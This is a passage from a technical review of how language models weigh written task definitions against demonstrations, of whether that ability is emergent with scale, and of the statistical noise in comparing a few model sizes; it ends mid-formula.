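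The drop is so large because nothing in the prompt yet indicates whether the description applies. If p is the probability that it does, the best prediction multiplies the description's values by p, and even a perfectly precise description leaves a fraction 1 − p² of the original squared error, or 19% when p = 0.9. When little is known about the five numbers in advance, each of the first few demonstrations removes about a fifth of the original error, so roughly four of them do as well as the description. A more detailed description can't reduce the error below this limit, but demonstrations can, because they help to show whether the description is right. After 100 demonstrations, the same unreliable description is worth 83.5 additional demonstrations.

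In the number task, the ideal prediction first updates the probability that the description applies:

π = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀).

L₁ is how likely the demonstrations are if the description is right, and L₀ is how likely they are if it is wrong. The prediction is then

π × (cm + nȳ) / (c + n) + (1 − π) × ȳ.

Take the earlier description with m = 510 and c = 36, and suppose that the prompt gives it a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999. With four demonstrations, the formulas give:

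| Average of demonstrations | Probability that the description applies | Ideal prediction | Prediction if the probability stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 98% | 513 | 516 |
| 600 | 64% | 548 | 527 |
| 700 | Almost 0% | 700 | 546 |

When the average is 540, the description is probably right and should dominate. At 700, it should have almost no influence.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three models with this kind of warning and made one description in ten irrelevant. The ideal value was now 5.0 demonstrations, compared with 0.3 for a predictor that never updates the 90% probability that the description is relevant. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 reached 5.0, GPT-6 Sol reached 4.8, and Haiku 5.5 reached 3.2. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol reached only about 1. So reasoning helped these two models disregard an irrelevant description as well as follow a good one.

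The models usually came close to the ideal answer only when the warning specified what would be true if the description was wrong. When the warning gave a 50% chance of error and described the mean in that case only as "unknown", 10% of GPT-6 Sol's answers and 15% of Opus 4.6's were close to the ideal. When the prompt specified the range from 100 to 999, the figures rose to 90% and 98%. The first version is harder to judge fairly because the ideal prediction depends on which range one assumes.

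Real task definitions rarely state a standard deviation, so Nguyen and colleagues also designed a test with written rules. A model had to sort messages into two folders according to one of 60 possible rules. For instance, a note in the prompt said that messages in the first folder must request a payment and that the other criterion was whether they concerned travel. This left two possible rules. With two sorted messages as demonstrations, the note was worth 11.4 demonstrations to an ideal predictor, 9.9 to Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning.

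GPT-6 Sol without reasoning had an even higher effective sample size, 13.5, but only because it learned little from demonstrations. Its squared error with the note was 0.130, nearly five times the ideal predictor's 0.027. The effective sample size compares a model only with itself, so a model that learns slowly from demonstrations can appear to use a description very well. Comparing models of different sizes therefore also requires looking at their errors.

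Informal wording caused problems even when the model reasoned. When a description said that the mean was about 510, "give or take" some amount, Haiku 5.5 repeated the description's number in 71% of its replies with reasoning, whatever the demonstrations suggested. "Give or take" doesn't specify a probability distribution, so there is no single correct answer. But with the least precise descriptions and four demonstrations, Haiku 5.5 gave the description a weight of 0.72. The ideal weight would be 0.20 if the same amount had been stated as a standard deviation.

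## Whether the effect is an emergent ability

Yin and colleagues called the fuller use of definitions "another emergent ability", a term with at least three senses. An ability may count as emergent because small models lack it and large ones have it, because it appears suddenly at a certain size, or because nobody could have predicted it from the results of smaller models. The first can be true without the other two. If a score starts at zero and rises by the same amount with every doubling of model size, the smallest models lack the ability and the largest have it, but it develops gradually and can be predicted by extending the trend from smaller models.

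### The 2022 definition and its evidence

The definition in Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper contains only the first condition, but the surrounding text adds the other two. On these tasks, performance stays close to random up to a critical model size and then rises well above random, and extrapolating from smaller models would miss the rise. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, combine all three conditions when they call a task emergent if it "unpredictably surges from random performance to above-random". The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, quotes a later comment in which Wei and colleagues exclude abilities that "arise smoothly" with scale. So the researchers who gave the term its current meaning seem to require all three conditions.

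The evidence for emergent abilities includes eight tasks on which larger models in five families did far better than smaller ones. On one of these, adding three-digit numbers, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6B parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13B got 8%, and one with 175B got 80%. Another task, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175B, and its developers suspected that its decoder-only design was to blame. PaLM, which is also decoder-only, later beat chance at 540B. This is a good example of how unpredictable the effect of size can be, since even GPT-3's developers guessed wrong.

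Wei and colleagues list instruction following as emergent at 68B parameters, based on results from FLAN. The thresholds for other abilities in their list range from 40M, for writing out the steps of an eight-digit addition, to 540B, for Word in Context. A 3B model can therefore be large enough to show an emergent ability in their sense.

They also warn that the model size at which an ability appears can change. PaLM scored above chance with 62B parameters on 14 tasks where the 175B GPT-3 and the 137B LaMDA, another Google model, did not. Instruction following is one of their own examples, because T0 and InstructGPT soon brought its benefits to smaller models. An ability is therefore absent from small models only under a particular training recipe. Havlík objects to the definition more generally. He argues that if researchers had built only very large models, they could not say which abilities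 smaller models lacked, but the large models' abilities would still exist and have the same causes.

### The argument about metrics

The best-known objection comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argue that many of the reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that a model's average loss per token, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative.
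2. The probability that the model gets a single token right is then p = exp(−loss), which also changes smoothly.
3. If an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only when all of them are right, the accuracy is about p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L.

The last step treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true. With invented numbers, where the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger, answers of five tokens give:

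| Model size | Loss per token | Single token correct, p | All five correct, p⁵ | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1B | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10B | 0.4 | 67% | 13.5% | 1.6 |
| 100B | 0.2 | 82% | 36.8% | 0.9 |
| 1,000B | 0.1 | 90% | 60.7% | 0.5 |

As model size increases, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, while the share of fully correct answers hardly changes between 100M and 1B parameters and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the 100M model would almost certainly get none right and would seem to lack the ability altogether.

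The same reasoning can be applied in reverse to estimate single-digit accuracy from the addition results. If each answer has three digits, getting 1%, 8% and 80% of whole sums right corresponds to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of single digits right. Between 13B and 175B, accuracy on whole sums rises about three times as much per doubling of model size as it does between 6B and 13B, but accuracy on single digits rises somewhat less per doubling than it does between 6B and 13B.

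Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four OpenAI models, with 350M to 175B parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump with model size. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance (the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer), performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

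Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities on these tests, over 92% of the cases appeared under two metrics. One requires the answer to match a target text exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. The percentage would mean more if they also said how many of the tests use those metrics. They found more direct evidence in LaMDA, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. This score measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. They also created jumps in small image networks, whose errors fell smoothly with size, by counting only the images with an error below a cut-off.

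A jump can arise even when the answer is a single token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a hidden score z grows with model size s as z = a log s + b and the model succeeds only if z exceeds a threshold. Success then switches from 0 to 1 at one size, although z grows smoothly. On a test with questions of varying difficulty, the switches happen at different sizes, so the average success rate should rise more gradually.

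For task definitions, the metric can also distort the size interaction, because the definition benefit is itself a difference between two scores. Suppose that a definition raises the accuracy on single tokens by five percentage points in both a small and a large model, and that an answer has four tokens:

| | Single token, without → with definition | Whole answer, without → with definition | Benefit on whole answers |
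|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% → 55% | 6.3% → 9.2% | 2.9 points |
| Large model | 80% → 85% | 41.0% → 52.2% | 11.2 points |

The large model seems to gain almost four times as much from the definition, but only because it started from a higher accuracy. Starting accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference between the two T5 models in the 2023 study, because their average scores without a definition were less than a point apart. It is a more serious problem for Lim and Lim's results with Roman numerals, which are based on exact matches.

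### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was still close to random. But they considered the lack of partial credit at best an incomplete explanation, since in many emergent tasks the model only has to choose an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that these tasks also have a threshold, because the model gets credit only if the correct option is the most probable one. They claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities are probably artefacts, not that language models never have any.

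In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence for real thresholds. They trained more than 30 models, with 300M to 32B parameters, on varying amounts of the same English and Chinese text. They then compared each model's pretraining loss with its performance on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

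For the two sets of exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but they point out that this can happen without any progress on the task. With four options, a model that gives each one a probability of 25% on every question scores 0.75, and a model that makes confident random guesses scores worse. The score can therefore improve simply because the model spreads probability more evenly across the options, and on these tests it was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. A smooth Brier curve is not enough to show that an ability was developing all along.

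Du and colleagues propose to define emergence by loss. An ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower one have it. For a fixed amount of training text, they use the formula

loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the model size, L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability appears when the loss falls to η, the model size at that point is

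N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

If η = 2.2 and we invent the values L∞ = 1.7, α = 0.25 and N₀ = 100M, the threshold is 16 × 100M = 1.6B parameters. If more training text lowered L∞ to 1.6, the threshold would drop to about 770M. This is one explanation of why thresholds move, and it implies that size matters mainly because it lowers the loss. It also fits the earlier results for OLMo-2-7B, which stayed the same size but began to apply defined word endings only after much more pretraining.

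The 2023 study can't separate the effect of size from that of loss, because T5-XL presumably had both more parameters and a lower pretraining loss than T5-Large. T5 and BART can't easily be compared by loss either, because they were trained on different texts. Du and colleagues did not examine instruction-tuned models, and they note that tuning can improve performance on some of the same tests.

The debate has since moved away from whether all jumps are artefacts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others. Sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal states during training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a jump between two model sizes can reflect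 chance differences between training runs, even when the metric is continuous.

### Abilities that come from the prompt

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) object on different grounds in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* In-context learning means working out how to do a task from demonstrations in the prompt. They argue that success achieved this way doesn't show that the model could already do the task. They suspect that instruction tuning lets a model do something similar with an instruction. To find out what models can do without either kind of help, they tested 20 models, both with five demonstrations and with none. The models had 60M to 175B parameters, and some were instruction-tuned. The 22 tasks included 14 that earlier researchers had identified as emergent in GPT-3.

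The most important results come from the untuned 175B GPT-3 without demonstrations. It showed a clear improvement over guessing that could not be predicted from the smaller models' results on only two of the 22 tasks. One tests the grammar of nonsense words and the other knowledge of Hindu mythology, and only the second was among the 14 supposedly emergent tasks. Two more tasks showed an unpredictable improvement, but of less than five percentage points. Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and similar abilities do not emerge without in-context learning, and that apparent emergence is a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

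An untuned model may fail without demonstrations only because it misinterprets the prompt. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewording the prompts and reading samples of the answers. They also counted the option closest in meaning to the model's output as its answer, so the output did not have to match the option's wording exactly.

Lu and colleagues have less direct evidence about instruction tuning. They gave no demonstrations to Flan-T5-Large, a tuned model with 770M parameters, and five to GPT-J, an untuned model with 6.7B. On 16 of 21 tasks, either both models did markedly better than guessing or neither did. They infer that tuned models follow instructions using the same mechanism that untuned models use to learn from demonstrations. But two models can also succeed on the same tasks because those tasks are easier, even if the models use different mechanisms.

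The objection applies differently when the ability in question is the use of the prompt itself. Lu and colleagues exclude in-context learning to find out what a model can do without it, but with task definitions this would remove what Yin and colleagues measured. Lu and colleagues also say that learning from a prompt is not itself emergent, because smaller models can do it too, though less well, which makes its growth predictable. The benefit of definitions fits this pattern, since even BART-Large gained a little from them.

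One of their observations fits less well. Flan-T5-Large did no better with demonstrations than without them, which they attribute to its small size, while GPT-J did improve. Under Wei and colleagues' rule for prompting techniques, a technique that helps only the larger model would count as emergent. But the two models also differ in design and training, so the comparison can't settle the question.

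### Emergence as a change inside the model

Krakauer and colleagues think that both sides of this debate misuse the word "emergence." In physics and biology, they argue, it means that a system becomes organized in a way that allows a new and simpler description. For example, one can predict how a fluid flows from its pressure and mass without following every molecule. The change doesn't have to be sudden or surprising. A sudden improvement isn't enough to show emergence either, because a computer program that lacks its last loop will fail until someone adds it and then work perfectly.

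They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- a new internal organization as the system grows;
- a rapid transition to such an organization;
- compressed internal representations that the model uses;
- new basic units for encoding regularities;
- the ability to apply what it learned on one task to others.

For a language model, they would require both good performance and evidence that a simplified internal representation produces it. Test scores alone are not enough, because training adjusts every part of the network towards good performance anyway.

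Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, provide some evidence of this kind. They studied Pythia models with 14M to 410M parameters on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. In a typical training run, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Probability is continuous, so the jump doesn't come from a scoring threshold. At the same point, some attention heads went from attending almost uniformly to focusing on the relevant tokens.

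To test whether this change was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns of up to 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump. This recovered most of the improvement. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average. But these jumps occur during training and don't have to produce a jump between finished models of different sizes. Nobody has shown that the use of task definitions depends on similar patterns.

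Krakauer and colleagues also describe an effect closely related to task definitions. In one experiment, people and monkeys could learn a set of associations by trial and error, which gradually produced a particular structure in their neural activity. A spoken explanation produced the same structure in people within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated such "instruction-mediated emergence" in a language model.

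David and Fomin's experiments with scrambled weekdays come fairly close to showing emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. A written description was enough to rearrange the models' internal map of the days, though the models may not have used that map to answer questions. Even the 2B Gemma model had a rough version of the map, so if this is emergence, small models can show it too.

### Task definitions under each sense

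The scores from the 2023 study make it possible to check whether the definition benefit grows suddenly. It was 1.5 points at 400M parameters, 4.0 at 770M and 9.4 at 3B. These sizes are unevenly spaced, so the growth has to be divided by the number of doublings between them, which is log₂(770/400) = 0.94 for the first step and log₂(3,000/770) = 1.96 for the second:

| Growth in benefit per doubling of size | BART-Large to T5-Large | T5-Large to T5-XL |
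|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Classification | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Generation | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The growth is almost the same in both steps, with no sign of a jump. Most classification labels are single words, so Rouge-L gives them either full credit or none. All-or-nothing scoring tends to exaggerate jumps, which makes the steady growth on classification tasks more convincing.

The benefit of the whole definition also does not fit the third sense, unpredictability. Extending a line through the results for BART-Large and T5-Large gives a predicted benefit of 4.0 + 1.96 × 2.6 = 9.1 points for T5-XL, and the actual benefit was 9.4.

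The agreement may be partly accidental, because the first step also involves a change of model family. If a T5 model with 400M parameters had gained 3 points from definitions, instead of BART-Large's 1.5, the growth in the first step would have been only about 1 point per doubling, and the benefit would seem to accelerate. If it had gained 0.5 points, the growth would have been 3.7 points per doubling and would seem to slow down. The two T5 models alone can't show the shape of the curve, since a straight line fits any two points.

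Whether the effect is emergent in the first sense depends on which model sizes are tested. All three models benefited from the full definition, so the ability isn't absent at any size in this range. But a line through the three results would reach zero at roughly 270M parameters. If Yin and colleagues had compared a 200M model with a 3B one, they might have found no benefit in the smaller model and a large benefit in the larger one. The effect would then have met the one-sentence definition of emergence, even though it grew steadily between those sizes.

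Yin and colleagues based their remark on something narrower, the added detail in the definitions. Removing it lowered the score by more than a point only for T5-XL, the largest model. If that loss is real and the small changes for the other two models are treated as zero, only the largest model uses the added detail. The 2023 claim therefore meets the first sense of "emergent", though it rests on a difference of only 1.5 points.

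It doesn't meet the second. Only one model shows the effect, so the results can't distinguish a jump at 3B from a gradual rise that began somewhere above 770M. As for the third, the two smaller models show no sign of the loss at 3B, but the values that would reveal a trend are smaller than the likely noise, so the trend can't be called unpredictable. The study also can't show whether the effect is emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, because Yin and colleagues measured only the models' answers.

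FLAN is a better candidate for an emergent ability than the 2023 result, because its tuning harmed the 8B model and helped the 68B one, which meets the rule Wei and colleagues set for techniques. But this is an effect of tuning rather than of the definition in the prompt. FLAN also tested no model between 8B and 68B, a gap of about three doublings, so the change could have been sudden or gradual.

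## What a comparison of two or three model sizes can show

The claim that larger models use more of the detail in a task definition rests on four average scores, two for each T5 model. All four would have differed slightly with other random seeds, other tasks or another pretrained model. Yin and colleagues measured only the variation across random seeds.

### Noise from training and from the choice of tasks

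Deleting the added detail lowered T5-XL's average by 1.47 points and raised T5-Large's by 0.49, so the size interaction is 1.96 points.

The standard error is the amount by which this figure would typically change if the researchers trained all the models again. If a model's score has a standard deviation of σ between seeds, an average over n seeds has a variance of σ²/n. The variances of independent averages add up even when one average is subtracted from another, so

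standard error = √((2σ_L² + 2σ_S²) / n),

where σ_L belongs to the larger model and σ_S to the smaller one.

Yin and colleagues don't give these deviations for the ablations. For full definitions on the official test tasks, they report 0.3 for T5-XL and 0.2 for T5-Large, each from three seeds. If the ablated models vary as much, the standard error is √((0.18 + 0.08)/3) = 0.29, and the interaction is nearly seven standard errors from zero.

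A standard deviation estimated from only three runs is so imprecise that the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. But the nine deviations reported for that experiment all lie between 0.1 and 0.4, which suggests that the typical value is about 0.26 and that a typical value much above 0.4 is unlikely. Even at 0.4, the interaction would be more than four standard errors from zero, so chance differences between tuning runs probably don't explain it.

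Repeating the training on the same tasks can't show how much the result depends on those tasks. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and Wang also includes differences between training seeds. Data noise comes from the choice of questions. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, the number right would vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another, so the gap is weak evidence about which model is better.

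For the 2023 study, the relevant choice is that of the 76 held-out tasks. If the effect of a deletion varies between tasks with standard deviation s, its average has a standard error of s/√76, or about s/8.7. Yin and colleagues published only averages, so s is unknown, but it is possible to calculate how large it would have to be to put each result within two standard errors of zero:

| Result | Points | Standard error from seeds | Value of s that would make it doubtful |
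|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL's loss without added detail | 1.47 | 0.24 | 6.4 |
| Size interaction, added detail | 1.96 | 0.29 | 8.5 |
| Size interaction, whole definition | 5.38 | 0.29 | 23.5 |

A standard deviation of 6.4 points between tasks would not be unusual, because each task has only 100 test examples and a few changed answers move its score by several points. The deletions also affect some tasks much more than others. Removing label lists, for instance, lowered scores by about 16 points on tasks with new labels but did not lower them on the rest. The tasks are also not fully independent, since 28 of the 32 classification tasks are text categorization. If the tasks came in groups of four with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would provide only as much information as 40 independent tasks, and the limit of 6.4 would drop to 4.6. The interaction for the whole definition is much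 more secure, because the standard deviation would have to exceed 23 points to put it in doubt.

Some of the other ablation results are also hard to explain if seeds are the only source of noise. Deleting both kinds of added detail lowered T5-XL's score less than deleting either one. If the two losses had added up, the total would have been 4.01 points instead of 1.47, and the gap is about seven times its standard error from seeds. T5-Large gained 2.46 points, or about 15 standard errors, when Yin and colleagues deleted everything about the input. A smaller model may really do better without this text, perhaps because the labels are then easier to find. If not, something besides the seed moves the scores by two points or more. T5-XL's score with full definitions also differed by 3.3 points between the ablation and compression experiments, and drawing different test examples would normally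 change it by less than one point.

The study has eight deletions, and any of them could have shown a difference between the models. If the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The deletions overlap, so the tests are not independent, but a difference that researchers pick out afterwards still needs stronger evidence than one they predicted.

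### One pretraining run per size

Yin and colleagues ran the instruction tuning three times for each model size, but always started from the same pretrained model of that size. If pretraining happened to make T5-XL unusually good at using definitions, all three of its runs would share that advantage.

Suppose that the benefit a model gets from a piece of text would vary with standard deviation τ if the model were pretrained again from scratch. A comparison of two sizes then has an extra variance of 2τ², however many tuning runs or tasks it includes. With τ = 1 point, this extra variance alone would put the interaction for added detail 1.4 standard errors from zero. The interaction for the whole definition would stay more than two standard errors from zero as long as τ was below 1.9 points.

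Studies that repeat pretraining are rare because of the cost. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pretraining, uses one seed per configuration and notes that other recent studies do the same. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) measures both kinds of variation for models of DNA, using three tuning runs from one pretrained model and three separate pretraining runs with one tuning run each. Estimating τ for task definitions would require an experiment with that design.

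The available evidence suggests that average scores are fairly stable across pretraining runs but that results on single tests are not. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three pretraining seeds gave average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the training method under study added 1.7 to 1.9 points each time. The method's effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight pretraining runs of 1.3B models, even when only the initial parameters varied.

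*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public collection of repeated runs, with ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. Average accuracy was generally consistent within each size. The only two outliers were 410M models whose training had become unstable, so a researcher who picked one of the ten 410M models at random would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier. Models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Agreement between seeds on individual questions was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

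### Abilities that appear in some runs only

For some abilities, few training runs score close to the average. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, one group of networks mostly succeeded and the other mostly failed. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. A researcher who trains one network per size will usually see something close to the most common result.

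The same task could therefore produce a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the initial parameters it produces in a small network have no meaningful relation to those in a large one.

A simple calculation shows how misleading a single pair of models can be. Suppose that 30% of small models and 80% of large ones learn to use a certain part of a definition. If researchers train one of each, the possible outcomes are:

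| Small model | Large model | Probability | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 56% | The ability emerges with size |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 24% | Size makes no difference |
| Fails | Fails | 14% | Neither model has the ability |
| Succeeds | Fails | 6% | The ability disappears with size |

None of these outcomes reveals that the ability became more likely but was already within reach of the small model.

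Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in larger models. Eighty times for each of two Qwen2.5 models, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the model further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU made up 10% of the training data, the 0.5B models split into two groups. One got almost no answers right because it failed to follow the answer format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5B models consistently scored around 25% or higher. The split in the smaller models also appeared in the loss, so scoring by accuracy did not create it. But the 1.5B models trained for five passes through the data and the 0.5B models for two, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Resetting the last layers also only imitates the variation between full pretraining runs.

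Chance can also make a larger model look worse. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using data that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the two rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

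Baherwani and colleagues used the ten Pythia runs per size to check whether abilities were present at the end of pretraining. On a task that required repeating a sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten did at 160M and at 410M. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. Most models of around 124M parameters failed a harder task, which was to work out from a sentence which of two people receives something. The size at which an ability becomes reliable therefore depends on the task. The study tested only elementary abilities in models below 1B parameters, so it doesn't show whether more complex abilities vary in the same way.

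These results are compatible with the stable averages in *PolyPythias*, which come from the same models. When a score combines many unrelated skills, lucky and unlucky outcomes tend to cancel out. The 2023 study averaged over 76 tasks, which should reduce the effect of luck somewhat. But if using added detail is a single skill that matters on many of those tasks, a model that failed to learn it would lose points on all of them, and averaging would not cancel out the loss.

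### Differences other than size

BART-Large can't substitute for a smaller T5 model because it belongs to another model family. Its size is also uncertain, since Yin and colleagues give it as 400M parameters in one place and 340M in another. If it has 400M, the benefit of definitions grows by 2.6 points per doubling of model size from BART-Large to T5-Large, which is close to the 2.7 points between the two T5 models, but with 340M the growth is only 2.1 points.

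With only the two T5 models left, steady growth and a single sudden step are both possible, but they make different predictions for other sizes:

| T5 model size | Benefit if growth is steady | Benefit after a single step between 770M and 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 770M | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5B | 6.7 | 4.0 or 9.4 |
| 3B | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 11B | 14.5 | 9.4 |

The difference of about five points at 11B should be large enough to detect. Wang and colleagues tuned an 11B model but measured the benefit of definitions only at 3B.

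Fitting a curve to only a few models gives little evidence of where a size threshold lies. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) tested whether models could combine facts from different documents. They fitted an S-shaped curve to results for models with about 8B, 12B and 13B active parameters (those a model uses for each token), together with a published result for a 70B model. The curve put the threshold at about 50B. Because the curve has four adjustable constants and was fitted to only four models, a good fit means very little, and Steele and Katz call the threshold highly speculative. Their results also show that a model's generation can matter a lot. Working as a team of agents, copies of the newer Llama-3 8B solved 80% of the reasoning tasks, compared with 20% for the older Llama-2 13B.

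Models from one family can still differ in how well the training settings suit them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models were much more sensitive than large ones to settings such as the learning rate. With settings chosen at random, 7.9% of 4M models came close to the best loss for their size, compared with 28.1% of 134M models. If researchers put the same limited effort into tuning every size, the smaller models will tend to fall further short of their best, which makes size look more important than it is.

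Lourie and colleagues studied pretraining in models far smaller than T5-Large (770M parameters), so the problem may be milder at that size. But Kung and Peng closed most of the gap between a 770M and a 3B T5 model by using better tuning settings. Nobody has tested whether such settings would also help the smaller model benefit more from definitions.

Models with the same number of parameters can also differ in depth and width. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, no single-layer network, however wide, handled the longer numbers, while some deeper networks did. On a related counting task, making the networks wider sometimes lowered average accuracy and making them deeper raised it. An apparent threshold in size may therefore be a threshold in depth, and two models with the same number of parameters can fall on different sides of it.

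### Scores close to the floor

BART-Large is also a poor test of whether small models use added detail, because it could barely do the tasks. With full definitions it scored 40.17, while the program that guesses labels and copies inputs scored 39.22. BART-Large's score therefore had little room to fall when part of the definition was removed.

Without added detail, BART-Large lost fewer points than T5-XL but a larger share of its lead over that program. T5-XL lost 1.47 points of its 14.41-point lead, or 10%, while BART-Large lost 0.36 points of its 0.95-point lead, or 38%. The small absolute loss is therefore not evidence that a 400M model ignores detail. The larger share doesn't show that BART-Large depends more on detail, since 0.36 points may be noise.

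A related concern is that a point may not be worth the same everywhere on the scale. A common way to allow for this is to convert a proportion p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. Treating the classification scores as percentages of correct answers, which is roughly right, gives:

| Model | Without definition | With definition | Benefit in points | Benefit in log-odds |
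|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 53.52 | 60.20 | 6.7 | 0.27 |
| T5-XL | 55.64 | 70.82 | 15.2 | 0.66 |

The definition multiplies T5-Large's odds of a correct answer by about 1.3 and T5-XL's by about 1.9, so the interaction with size remains when the gains are measured in odds. Most other reasonable scales would give the same result. The definition raises T5-Large from 53.52 to 60.20 and T5-XL from 55.64 to 70.82. Both gains include the range from 55.64 to 60.20, which cancels out in the comparison. To remove the interaction, a scale would have to count the 2.1 points from 53.52 to 55.64 as much as the 10.6 points from 60.20 to 70.82.

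A scale that corrects for guessing can reverse which model benefits more from definitions. Random labels scored 53.36, only 0.16 points below T5-Large without a definition. Subtracting the score for guessing before taking log-odds gives T5-Large a benefit of 3.9 and T5-XL a benefit of 2.5. But this order depends entirely on the 0.16-point gap, which is well within the noise. If T5-Large had scored one point above guessing without a definition, its benefit would have been 2.1, and T5-XL would have been ahead again. Corrected log-odds magnify noise too much to be useful this close to the guessing score, so the uncorrected scores are more trustworthy here.

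The interaction for added detail does not depend on the scoring scale in this way. T5-Large's score went up and T5-XL's went down, and both would do so on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. The doubt about that result comes from noise.

### A more informative design

A better study would first compare the models task by task, since they all answer the same questions. Each task i then gives its own estimate of the size interaction, dᵢ. The average of these values is the usual interaction, and their spread gives its standard error directly. Differences in overall scores between easy and difficult tasks no longer add noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Sida Wang finds that an unpaired comparison of two models that solve about half of the problems needs a difference of about 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing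 combined with averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. In Wang's data, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so averaging is often worth the extra computation.

The number of tasks limits what a study can detect, and averaging can't remove that limit. If dᵢ has a standard deviation of 10 points between tasks, a study with 76 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 3.2 points. Detecting 2 points with the same reliability would take about 196 tasks. The number of seeds can matter just as much when training is less stable than it was for T5. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied more between tuning runs of a 35B model than between any of the training methods compared. Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would have taken about 11 seeds per method, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40.

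Data from several model families call for a regression that estimates the interaction while allowing families and questions to differ. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) uses one to compare answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. For task definitions, the equivalent would be

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ log P + β₂c + β₃c log P + adjustments for family, task and question,

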